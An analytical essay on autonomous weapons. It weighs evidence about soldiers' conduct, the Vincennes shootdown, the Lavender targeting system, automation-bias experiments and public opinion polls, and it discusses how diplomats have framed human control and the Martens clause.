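The US Army's 2006 survey in Iraq, on which Arkin relies, asked troops about their conduct. According to Harben's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007), an Army team gathered the data between August and October 2006. Commanders in Iraq had asked the team to study battlefield ethics, for the first time, so that they could improve training. The survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*.

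In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, 10% of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated noncombatants or damaged property when it was not necessary. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that all noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and more than a third of the troops would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour, so most did not expect to do what Thompson did. About a third said they had insulted civilians, according to the Sun Journal.

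These answers make it hard to assume that soldiers usually feel for the civilians around them, but they are weak evidence about killing. The 10% figure combines hurting people with breaking their belongings, so some of the troops who admitted to it may only have smashed a door. Other troops may have done much worse and not admitted it.

The survey also measured how many soldiers mistreated civilians, not how often they did so. Suppose that every soldier met civilians 500 times during a tour, and that each of the 10% mistreated a civilian once. The rate would be one case in 5,000 encounters. If each offender did it 50 times, the rate would be one in 100, but the survey would still report 10%. Arkin would need the rate per encounter to compare soldiers with a machine.

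The survey found that soldiers who served long and repeated tours were angrier and more likely to lash out at civilians. Commanders can therefore improve soldiers' conduct by sending them home sooner.

### The Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both military and civilian aircraft. About seven minutes after detecting the plane, the ship fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

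Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's computers had recorded the engagement, so his team could compare the data with what the crew reported afterwards.

| | Ship's recorded data at launch | Crew's report after the attack |
|---|---|---|
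| Altitude | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Direction | Climbing | Descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Military identification code | None | A code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |

The trouble began when a sailor's separate receiver picked up the identification code once, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had not adjusted the receiver to follow the airliner. He announced an F-14. From then on, some of the crew seem to have interpreted whatever they saw as part of an attack, which is the "scenario fulfillment" that Arkin hopes machines will avoid. One man kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was yelling. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed this on without checking his own screen, which would have shown the aircraft climbing.

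Captain Will Rogers did show some restraint. His adviser wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but Rogers waited. Another officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. But Rogers was also directing the fight with the gunboats, and had less than a minute for the final decision. On the nearby frigate Sides, the captain noted the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. He was under less pressure because his ship was not in the gunfight.

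The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis, the ship's computer system. This is the best reason to think a machine could have done better, but it is not conclusive. Among Fogarty's superiors, General George Crist thought the false report that the airliner was descending might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. The airliner had also taken off from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. A machine with broad criteria for an attack, like those in the Patriot that shot down the Tornado, might have fired too.

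The investigation does not support the claim in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that its designers had left this to human judgement. The large screens in front of the captain also could not show changes in altitude, so he depended on his crew to report them. The data were right, but the way the system presented them made the crew's mistake harder to catch.

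### Twenty seconds per target

The crew of the Vincennes had to interpret raw data, whereas the user of a decision-support system may only have to approve or reject a recommendation. Israel's use of such a system in Gaza has caused the most heated debate about whether approving a recommendation amounts to making a decision.

*Lavender*, Abraham's (2024) investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, reported that an AI system of that name had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants whom the army might kill. Early in the war, according to the article, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists without having to check why it had picked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. One unnamed source, quoted by Longreads (2024), said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". He said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising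 a bombing, just to make sure the person was a man. Another source told +972 that the check took only a few seconds, according to Common Dreams.

The Israeli military disputes this. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI, but said that the output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions. Kahn and her co-authors, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to require in an identification.

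The 20-second claim therefore rests on unnamed sources and remains disputed. The military could be right that people decide even if the source is right that they barely looked, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still formally made the decision.

Checking only that the target is a man would catch very few errors. +972 reported that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. Suppose it proposes 1,000 people, 100 of whom are not militants, and 20 of those 100 are women. The officer removes the women and approves the other 980, including 80 who are not militants, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 8%. Reviewing the list takes him five and a half hours at 20 seconds per name and would take nearly 170 hours at ten minutes per name, so a commander who wants many targets quickly has a strong reason to prefer the short check.

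Comparing how often the officer approves right and wrong proposals measures his judgement better than timing him does. An army could do this by mixing known mistakes into the list. An officer who approves 98% of the correct proposals and 97% of the planted mistakes is adding almost nothing, whether he takes 20 seconds or an hour. If he instead approves only 30% of the mistakes, he is exercising judgement, even if he works fast. Nobody has published such figures for Lavender.

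Human judgement may also enter earlier, when commanders decide how sure they must be of a target and how many civilian deaths they will accept. If Kahn and colleagues are right about Lavender, most of the judgement went into those decisions. People would then be responsible for the results, but the army might have bombed a man's house without anyone having thought about him in particular.

### Experiments with advice that may be wrong

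Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine, even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for it in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Each participant looked at ten partly hidden aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and said whether they were friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion and the participant could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in training. The researchers chose at random whether the advice would be right.

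People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving its advice. The rate rose to 25% among people who knew a little more, then fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was often correct.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. Using a statistical model, they estimate that cadets followed an AI's wrong advice 8.3% of the time, and the comparison group 18.2%, in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was,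 changing their answers 8.5% of the time for a thoroughly tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in training. The comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

Training may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish that it does. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did, by which time many more people had used chatbots. They also got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, so they had less need of advice. The difference between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military at present (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

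Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but this figure is weak evidence of widespread distrust of machines. It is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of them. Taken literally, it would mean that people ignored around nine in ten pieces of correct advice. Many of them had presumably already given the right answer, so they had nothing to change.

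In both experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. The officers in the +972 account saw Lavender's output first, which probably makes it harder to form an independent view. Armies could have officers assess the evidence before they see the machine's proposal, but this would take up much of the time the machine was meant to save.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people also put in less effort when the AI's prediction seemed certain. Participants nonetheless gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of over-reliance with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A targeting system that is nearly always right may therefore make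 the people who are there to catch its rare mistakes worse at doing so.

The experiments measure attention and trust but do not measure mercy. Identifying the tail of an aircraft does not require participants to decide whether a person should die, and none of them had just lost a friend or were under enemy fire.

### What would count as a comparison

Anyone who wants to argue from cases can find one to suit almost any conclusion.

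| | People went along with the machine's data | People did not |
|---|---|---|
| The data were right | The captain of the Sides left the airliner alone. | The crew of the Vincennes misread the data, and 290 people died. |
| The data were wrong | The Patriot crew fired on the Tornado. | Petrov reported a false alarm. |

The table shows that each of these things can happen, but not how often. Working that out would require knowing how many other officers doubted a warning and how many of them were right, and nobody collected those cases. People remember Petrov because the stakes were enormous and he was right. Scharre's decision about the girl became known because he wrote a book, which most soldiers who hold fire never do. Many unlawful killings also stay hidden because the killers and their friends keep quiet.

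To calculate a rate, researchers need a record of every occasion on which someone could have fired, including those on which nobody did. They could show the scenes used to test a weapon to soldiers, remote operators and people who approve the weapon's proposals. They would then count how often each group attacked someone it should have spared, or spared someone who then killed.

The test would need many scenes. If soldiers wrongly attacked 2% of civilians and a machine 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 independent civilian encounters for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial with 50 scenes would probably show no mistakes by the machine and perhaps one by the soldiers, which is too small a difference to show which was better.

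If the researchers score answers only by what the law permits, a soldier who spares a lawful target out of pity will appear not to have recognised it. The Rangers' decision to leave the girl alone could then count as an error. The researchers should therefore record such cases separately and ask the soldiers why they held fire. The results can't settle whether this mercy is worth the risk to the soldiers' own side, because that is a question of values.

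Simulations will miss the worst human conduct, such as massacres, and what a machine does when a government gives it criminal orders. Researchers would also need records from real operations, but counting only recorded violations would make soldiers look better than they are. A weapon can log every detection and shot, while much of what soldiers do leaves no record unless a comrade reports it, and in the Iraq survey fewer than half of the troops said they would.

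## What the public objects to

In surveys, most people who express a view on autonomous weapons oppose them. Some think that a machine without judgement or compassion should not decide who dies, while others expect it to kill the wrong people, a problem that better engineering might one day prevent. Many people hold both views, and the reason they give first does not reliably show which one matters more to them.

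### The reasons people give

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov. She reports in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter* that 55% opposed autonomous weapons and 26% were at least somewhat in favour. Nearly 40% of all respondents were strongly opposed. She also asked people to explain their views in their own words, and had sorted about half of the replies when she wrote the article. Among opponents, the most common reason was that machines cannot judge a situation as well as a human can. Many mentioned accountability, empathy or machine error, and a good number called the idea frightening or repulsive. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops.

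People who worry about a machine's judgement may expect it to make mistakes, or they may object to leaving moral judgement out of the decision. One respondent who had served in the armed forces wrote that a person could see that supposed enemy fighters were really a group of children, and that a machine would not. Better software might prove that prediction wrong, but it would not address another respondent's fear of giving up all consideration of right and wrong. Concern about judgement was the most common reason in Carpenter's survey, but that does not show whether people would object to a machine that could recognise the children.

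Opposition was higher among people with military connections than among the general public, and highest among serving troops, one of whom called humans "the moral check on military actions". But an ordinary sample of 1,000 Americans includes only a handful of serving troops, so this is weak evidence of what the armed forces think.

*Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Ipsos, 2021) reports a much larger poll, which gave opponents a set of reasons to choose from. Ipsos questioned 20,505 adults in 28 countries between November 2020 and January 2021, on behalf of the campaign for a ban. On average, 61% opposed using the weapons in war and 21% supported it. Opposition reached 76% in Sweden, while 56% of respondents in India were in favour.

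| Reason | Share of opponents who chose it |
|---|---|
| The weapons cross a moral line, because machines should not be allowed to kill | 66% |
| They would be unaccountable | 53% |
| They would be subject to technical failures | 42% |
| They would be illegal | 24% |

The survey's wording favours the apparent result that morality matters more to people than reliability. "Technical failures" suggests a breakdown, and none of the four reasons mentions a working weapon that mistakes a farmer for a fighter. Someone who feared that mistake might well have chosen the moral reason instead. Ipsos also first told people that the United Nations was reviewing the weapons' strategic, legal and moral implications, which may have made them think about morality.

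Overall opposition had hardly changed in two years. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* gives the same average for December 2018, up from 56% in January 2017. Ipsos ran another poll in 27 countries in autumn 2024, but its announcement, *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024), describes the method without giving the results. The 2020–21 poll is therefore still the best international evidence on people's stated reasons, although it predates the heavy use of drones in Ukraine and the arrival of chatbots.

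### The dispute over wording

Some people accused the campaign of frightening the public with the phrase "killer robots". Carpenter tested this by asking half of her sample about "lethal robots" and the other half about weapons described in dry military language. The answers hardly differed, but with 500 people in each half, she could easily have missed a real difference of a few percentage points.

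Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive, raised a different objection, that a bare question leaves out the reasons a government would give for wanting the weapons. In a 2016 experiment, he told some Americans that autonomous weapons were more effective than the alternatives, or that they would protect American troops, and told others that they were no more effective. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons offend the "public conscience", a phrase in the laws of war that campaigners had invoked. His participants were not a representative sample, but most of those he gave no context opposed the weapons, as most of Carpenter's had.

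Carpenter objected that Horowitz had asked people to think only about short-term military need, leaving out harm to civilians and the gradual dehumanisation of war. She compared this to asking people about torture in a scenario where a bomb is about to go off. In a comment under Horowitz's reply, she wrote that he had in effect asked people to set aside their consciences while they answered.

Horowitz replied that no question is neutral. Someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones, whatever she thinks of autonomy, and people who have never considered the subject may have no settled view. He had not included a scenario in which the weapons performed worse than other weapons, because Carpenter had already shown that opposition was high without such a scenario.

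Carpenter's survey is better evidence of how people first react to autonomous weapons. Horowitz's experiment is more useful for judging how well that reaction holds up when people hear arguments for the weapons, but it didn't test arguments against them. Its results show that a government could win people over if nobody argued back, but in a real debate opponents would describe the civilians such a weapon might kill.

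In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, Millar and Moon explain why including a purpose in a poll question can mislead. They imagine a poll asking whether a government should develop "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. People who fear terrorism might say yes without knowing what a phased cyclotron is. Mentioning terrorists or endangered soldiers can also make people angry, and anger affects moral judgement. In one experiment they cite, people who had watched a video of a bully beating up a teenager wanted harsher punishment for someone else, whose carelessness had led to an injury.

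Survey questions that give no background are also biased, because people who know nothing about the weapons may picture the robot from *The Terminator*. Both authors worked on the Open Roboethics initiative, whose international survey found that most respondents opposed the weapons, according to Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* (2015).

Researchers can avoid the problem by describing a single mission and asking which of two weapons a commander should use. Both weapons then serve the same purpose, so fear of terrorism cannot explain a preference for either one.

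### A choice between two drones

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, used this design with 999 Americans in June 2022. Participants read about a UN-backed force fighting the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force has learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander can send either of two drones. A remote pilot chooses the target for one, and a computer program chooses it for the other. The researchers warned all participants that a strike might hit civilians by mistake, then asked which drone the commander should use.

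They randomly assigned people to five groups, which received different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. The table shows four of them. Each odds ratio compares a group's odds of choosing the autonomous drone with the odds for the group in the row above. If 7 people in 100 choose it, for example, the odds are 7 to 93. The researchers give the 7% figure in their text. The other percentages are estimates made by multiplying the odds by each ratio in turn.

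| What the group read about the risk to civilians | Odds ratio against the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | – | 7% |
| The two drones carry the same risk | 2.0 | About 13% |
| The remote-controlled drone is somewhat riskier | 10.2 | About 61% |
| The remote-controlled drone is much riskier | 1.2 (could easily be chance) | About 66% |

Learning that the risks were equal roughly doubled the odds, so some people had probably assumed that the machine would make more mistakes. The researchers confirmed this in a separate survey of 300 Americans, who read the same story without any figures. On average, respondents estimated a 55% risk of misidentification for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. In the main experiment, most of those who saw no figures and preferred the pilot gave the danger of mistakes as their reason.

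Fear of mistakes explains only part of the objection. Even when the researchers said the risks were equal, nearly nine in ten people still wanted the pilot. Some wrote that if anyone does the killing, it should be a person, or that humans, unlike computers, have compassion. But many people would give up this preference for a modest gain in safety, and the swing between the second and third rows is by far the largest in the experiment.

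The fifth group read that the risks were equal and also that the army would hold officers accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. This made no significant difference, but the result is not conclusive, since a sentence in a survey promising accountability might not convince anyone. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less likely to choose it. The 53% of opponents in the Ipsos poll who mentioned accountability may have recognised a real problem that had little effect on their view.

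Some philosophers think a machine violates a person's dignity when it selects that person for death. To test for this concern, the researchers surveyed the participants again a month later, and 836 responded. They were asked how strongly they agreed that even terrorists deserve dignified treatment, that only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and that executing prisoners by an autonomous device would be a worse violation of their dignity. People who agreed more strongly were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but this link was weaker when that drone was safer.

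This link is unsurprising, because the belief that only humans should kill humans nearly implies a preference for the pilot. Other answers suggest that few people think about the matter in terms of dignity. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a piloted drone and being killed by one controlled by a program, although 41% thought the latter was less ethical. The public seems to have a moral objection that doesn't depend on dignity, which may reassure philosophers who distrust the word.

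### Brazil, Germany, China and Japan

Americans may be unusual, and the Nigerian story concerned insurgents few of them would want to protect. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka therefore ran another experiment with Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk of mistakes and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, people in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than elsewhere. The summary doesn't give the size of these effects, so the response to risk may still have been stronger in some countries than in others.

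*Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems* (Arai and Matsumoto, 2023) reports a study in Japan in which participants chose whether a country at war should send soldiers or autonomous weapons into an enemy city. Sending soldiers would cause casualties among 10 of their own soldiers, 100 enemy fighters and 100 enemy civilians. Sending autonomous weapons would cause no casualties on their own side and 100 in total on the enemy's. Of the 445 people whose answers the researchers kept, 49% would use the autonomous weapons, 24% would not and the rest found it hard to decide. In the same situation, 57% would use remotely controlled weapons.

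Arai and Matsumoto suggest that public attitudes have shifted from negative to rather positive. Their survey cannot show a change, because they asked a very different question from the earlier polls. Halving the casualties is a strong argument, yet it persuaded only about half of the participants. The researchers also discarded 755 of their 1,200 responses for poor quality, so the remaining participants may have been unusually attentive.

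People's reasons for refusing look like good evidence of a moral objection. Nearly half of those who would not use the weapons said it is against human dignity for machines to kill and injure people, and only 12% mentioned technical failure. This differs from the American result on dignity, perhaps because the Japanese participants picked a single reason from a short list.

Arai and Matsumoto also asked the same people whether using the weapons would increase or reduce civilian casualties. Whatever reason they later chose for refusing, 65 of the 107 refusers said that it would increase them. This was impossible on the story's figures, because the enemy's total casualties with the weapons were no higher than its civilian casualties without them. Some participants may have misread the figures, and others may not have believed them. Of those who expected a reduction in civilian casualties, 78%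 would use the weapons, compared with 41% of those who expected an increase.

### Trust, blame and the people in the sights

Two recent lines of research look at how people see the operator and the target. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans, varying how much a military system did without a human. Greater autonomy had little effect on whether people thought the system was reliable, but it reduced interpersonal trust, roughly the trust one person has in another.

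This supports the idea that people object to the absence of a human, not only to the risk of errors. It is also hard to reconcile with the American survey in which people expected more mistakes from an autonomous drone than from a piloted one. One possible explanation is that those people rated the two drones side by side, which encourages people to look for a difference. Someone who rates only one system may not think about how a pilot would have done.

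Zwald and his co-authors also found that when a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the operator less if the machine had more autonomy. This is probably fair to the operator, but it may worry anyone who relies on the fear of blame to keep soldiers careful. The finding concerns only the operator, so people may have blamed the commander or manufacturer more.

Campaigners argue that autonomous weapons reduce their targets to data points. If so, the public might care less about who dies. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, points out that nobody had properly tested this. In earlier experiments on American drone strikes, he and his colleagues varied details such as the target's skin colour, sex and location. Support was highest when participants learned none of these details. Lushenko thinks that knowing more about a target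 may humanise them. That is plausible, although an extra detail might also lower support by making people wonder whether the target is guilty.

He has since pursued the question in an experiment with representative samples of Americans and Israelis. The experiment varies whether an operator or a machine makes the decision, and whether words or pictures present the target as less than human. His article gives his expectations, in particular that pictures will probably matter more than words, but no results. The claim that autonomous weapons make the public more indifferent to their victims is still a reasonable guess.

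### Other weapons and other uses of AI

People object to some weapons regardless of what those weapons do in a particular strike. For *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 American adults in January 2023 to judge hypothetical military strikes. The researchers randomly varied the expected civilian casualties, the chance of success and the type of weapon to estimate the effect of each separately. Casualties mattered most, but the weapon also mattered when everything else was the same. Respondents liked cyberattacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often favored a strike with a weapon they liked better over a strike that was more effective or killed fewer people.

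Autonomous weapons were not on the list, but the experiment shows that people can remain averse to a type of weapon even when the casualty figures are favourable. A low error rate may therefore not remove all resistance to autonomous weapons. It is less clear whether people would view them more like cyberattacks, which seem clean and precise, or more like chemical weapons. Adding them to the same experiment would be an easy way to find out.

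The newest large survey suggests that the public does object, but less strongly than the Ipsos polls imply. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) used 9,000 responses that Ipsos collected in January 2026, 1,000 each from China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

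The autonomous defence system was the least popular of the six in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain (3.89). People may have judged it more kindly than the weapons in the Ipsos polls because it was defensive and its targets were "enemy units", with no mention of civilians. The Ipsos polls asked about weapons that select and attack targets in war, which sounds more threatening. Opinion may also have shifted in the five years between the surveys, but the questions are too different to tell.

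Jungherr and his co-authors also measured principled opposition by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. They then estimated how well this opposition predicted people's ratings, on a standardised scale where 0 means no link. The figure was −0.02, practically zero, for all six uses together and −0.17 for the autonomous defence system alone. People with a principled objection therefore apply it to the autonomous defence system but do not extend it to satellite images.

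A belief that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor, at 0.74 for the autonomous system. People seem to judge a weapon they have never seen partly by their opinion of the AI they know. If so, a popular chatbot could increase acceptance of autonomous weapons more than a general's speech would, and a scandal over civilian AI could reduce it. But the survey measured both attitudes at the same time, so it cannot show that one causes the other.

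More surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more willing to let armed forces use it. The researchers suggest that these people may think AI is too powerful to leave to an enemy, and they cite other work linking competition with rivals to support for military AI. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more in favour of military use. The pattern may also arise because some people choose high numbers on almost any survey question, which would make support appear to rise with both perceived benefits and perceived risks.

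### Separating a moral objection from a belief about risk

Someone with a firm moral objection to autonomous weapons will keep it whatever she learns about error rates. Someone worried only about mistakes should have no preference if she believes that the machine and the pilot make equally many, and should prefer the machine if she believes that it makes fewer. A third person may think it wrong to let a machine choose targets but accept that wrong if it saves enough lives. Purves and Leveringhaus hold views of this kind, which are still moral objections even though the lives saved by better machines could outweigh them.

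The two-drone experiment roughly shows how many Americans hold each position. About a third still wanted the pilot when he was much more likely than the machine to kill civilians by mistake, and they are the most likely to have a firm objection. Roughly half preferred the pilot when the risks were equal but would have switched to the machine for a modest reduction in risk. Only about one in eight chose the machine at equal risk.

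The one-third figure probably overestimates the share of firm objectors, because it includes anyone who did not believe the stated risks. The researchers checked whether people could recall the risk they had read about, but not whether they believed it. The Japanese survey shows how large the difference between recall and belief could be. Some of the people who preferred the pilot when the risks were equal may also have doubted the figures and assumed that he was still the safer choice.

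A better experiment would first ask participants what they thought the weapon's true error rate was, and analyse separately those who accepted the stated figure. It would then improve the machine step by step for each participant until they switched or said that nothing would persuade them. Researchers could also set the mission at sea, miles from any civilian, where someone who feared only for civilians would have no reason to insist on a pilot. The experiment should also let participants reject both drones, because otherwise an opponent of all drone strikes has to pick one and is counted as supporting it.

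Another useful variation would keep the human but take away his judgement. The pilot might have one second to approve each target that a program proposes, as critics fear already happens with decision-support systems. If people disliked this as much as full autonomy, that would be good evidence that they value human judgement. If they accepted it, they would be asking only for a human presence.

Experiments suggest that many people would accept machines that made clearly fewer mistakes. Rosendorf and his co-authors warn that a ban might therefore lose public support if the technology improved, and they advise campaigners to combine moral arguments with arguments about accidents. But acceptance may be harder to win outside a survey. Survey participants are given the error rate as a fact by researchers with no stake in the weapon. The public would get the figure from an army or a manufacturer,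 and would be right to ask how they had tested it.

This support could also be easy to lose. According to psychological research cited in the same paper, people tolerate mistakes by humans much better than mistakes by machines. An autonomous weapon with half the error rate of human pilots would still kill some civilians, and people would probably hear more about those deaths than about the deaths it had prevented. Choosing a weapon over a more dangerous one is also weak support, because a person can prefer the safer of two drones and still wish that her country would use neither.

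### Whether officials and officers take notice

Campaigners have used polls to press governments for a treaty, which can only help if officials care what the public thinks. Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) announced that 73% of people surveyed in ten European countries wanted their government to work for a ban, while 13% did not. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) publicised the results of the Ipsos poll in 28 countries.

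There is some evidence that public opinion influences officials, at least on related subjects. Allison, Herzog and Sukin cite a 2022 experiment by Chu and Recchia in which senior politicians changed their views on international issues after seeing opinion data. Lin-Greenberg found in 2021 that public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. In 2025 Smetana and colleagues reported that public preferences could affect how willing policymakers were to support using nuclear weapons. None of this work concerns autonomous weapons, and an official who changes an answer in an experiment may not change a policy under opposing pressure from allies, budgets and rivals.

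The public probably has even less influence because the subject has a low profile. Horowitz noted in 2016 that most Americans did not care much about autonomous weapons. A minister who reads that 61% of voters oppose a weapon may reasonably conclude that very few of them will let it decide their vote. An accident that killed many civilians could quickly make voters care more, and officials who remembered the polls would know which way opinion was likely to turn.

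Leaders also influence public opinion. When the Biden administration decided to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, more Democrats supported the decision than opposed it, while most Republicans opposed it. Americans generally like cluster munitions less than ordinary bombs, but party loyalty seems to have affected how much weight they gave that preference. A president who wanted autonomous weapons could presumably persuade many of his own supporters to accept them.

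Officers may have a similar effect. In Carpenter's survey, many people who opposed the campaign for a ban did not particularly like the weapons, but thought the armed forces, not campaigners, should make such decisions. These people would be among the most likely to listen if serving officers publicly objected to letting machines choose whom to kill.

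## How states have written human judgement into proposed rules

One fairly direct way for public opinion to influence the laws of war is the Martens clause, a sentence long included in treaties on the conduct of war that appeals to "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners argue from it that weapons most people find abhorrent may already be unlawful. But diplomats in Geneva have spent far more time on a different phrase, repeatedly rewording its description of what people must do when a machine selects the targets.

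### The Martens clause

Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed the Martens clause at the Hague peace conference of 1899, when states could not agree on how to treat civilians who take up arms against an occupier. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS contains a version of it. Where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants are still protected by principles that come from custom, from "the principles of humanity" and from "the dictates of public conscience". The mention of combatants matters because most philosophical objections to autonomous weapons concern fighters whom the law allows an attacker to kill.

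Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. On the narrowest reading, it only confirms that customary law still applies where no treaty does, so a weapon not covered by a treaty is unlawful only if a customary rule forbids it. Britain made a similar argument when the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in the 1990s, and Russia argued that later treaties had made the clause redundant. On the broadest reading, humanity and public conscience can make a weapon unlawful by themselves. The court's 1996 opinion gave each side some support. It called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but it did not conclude that nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance.

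The tribunal on the Yugoslav wars adopted a middle reading in its Kupreškić judgment of 2000. The judges held that courts should refer to humanity and conscience when a rule is imprecise, but that these are not independent sources of law.

The broad reading is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. Polls show that most people dislike them, but the size of the majority depends on how pollsters describe the weapon, and no court has said how large it would have to be. The clause also applies only to cases that treaties do not cover, and a government can argue that they already cover autonomous weapons. Israel told the expert group in September 2026 that existing international humanitarian law is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions, according to a United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software.

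The middle reading is more promising. The proportionality rule does not specify how much weight to give a civilian's life, and the clause gives a lawyer some basis for arguing that a person must decide this. That would support a duty to exercise human judgement, which is weaker than a ban. Campaigners can also cite the clause as a reason for states to write a new rule, and its legal force hardly matters for that purpose.

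### Meaningful human control

In 2013, Heyns made an early statement of the moral objection at the UN, writing in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that robots "should not have the power of life and death". The British group Article 36 soon gave diplomats a more practical proposal to negotiate over when it called for "meaningful human control" of individual attacks.

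Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) links meaningful human control to empathy. It argues that people tend to feel the weight of taking a life, which can restrain them, but only if they control whom to target and when to fire. It also quotes the Holy See's statement to a CCW meeting that "prudential judgement cannot be put into algorithms".

In Catholic moral thought, prudence is the practical wisdom to apply general principles to a particular case. The Holy See's claim therefore resembles McDowell's doubt that anyone can write morality down as a code, and it faces the same reply, that trained systems do not work from a written code. But Catholic thought also treats prudence as a virtue that only a person can have, so a machine's choices would not be prudent however good they became. Pope Francis drew the conclusion in June 2024, when he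 told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. This argument is a reason to forbid even a very accurate weapon, though it may not persuade governments that do not share its view of the person.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) makes a narrower argument that does not rely on theology. It accepts that a well-designed weapon could comply with the rule of distinction. But it argues that proportionality depends on values and on interpreting the situation, not on numbers, so a minimum of human control is indispensable. This argument is easier to defend because it requires a person only for the judgement that has no measurable right answer.

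Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that human control should help to hold someone accountable and should ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. A weapon could meet the first aim but not the second if, for instance, an officer signed for a strike that she had no part in choosing.

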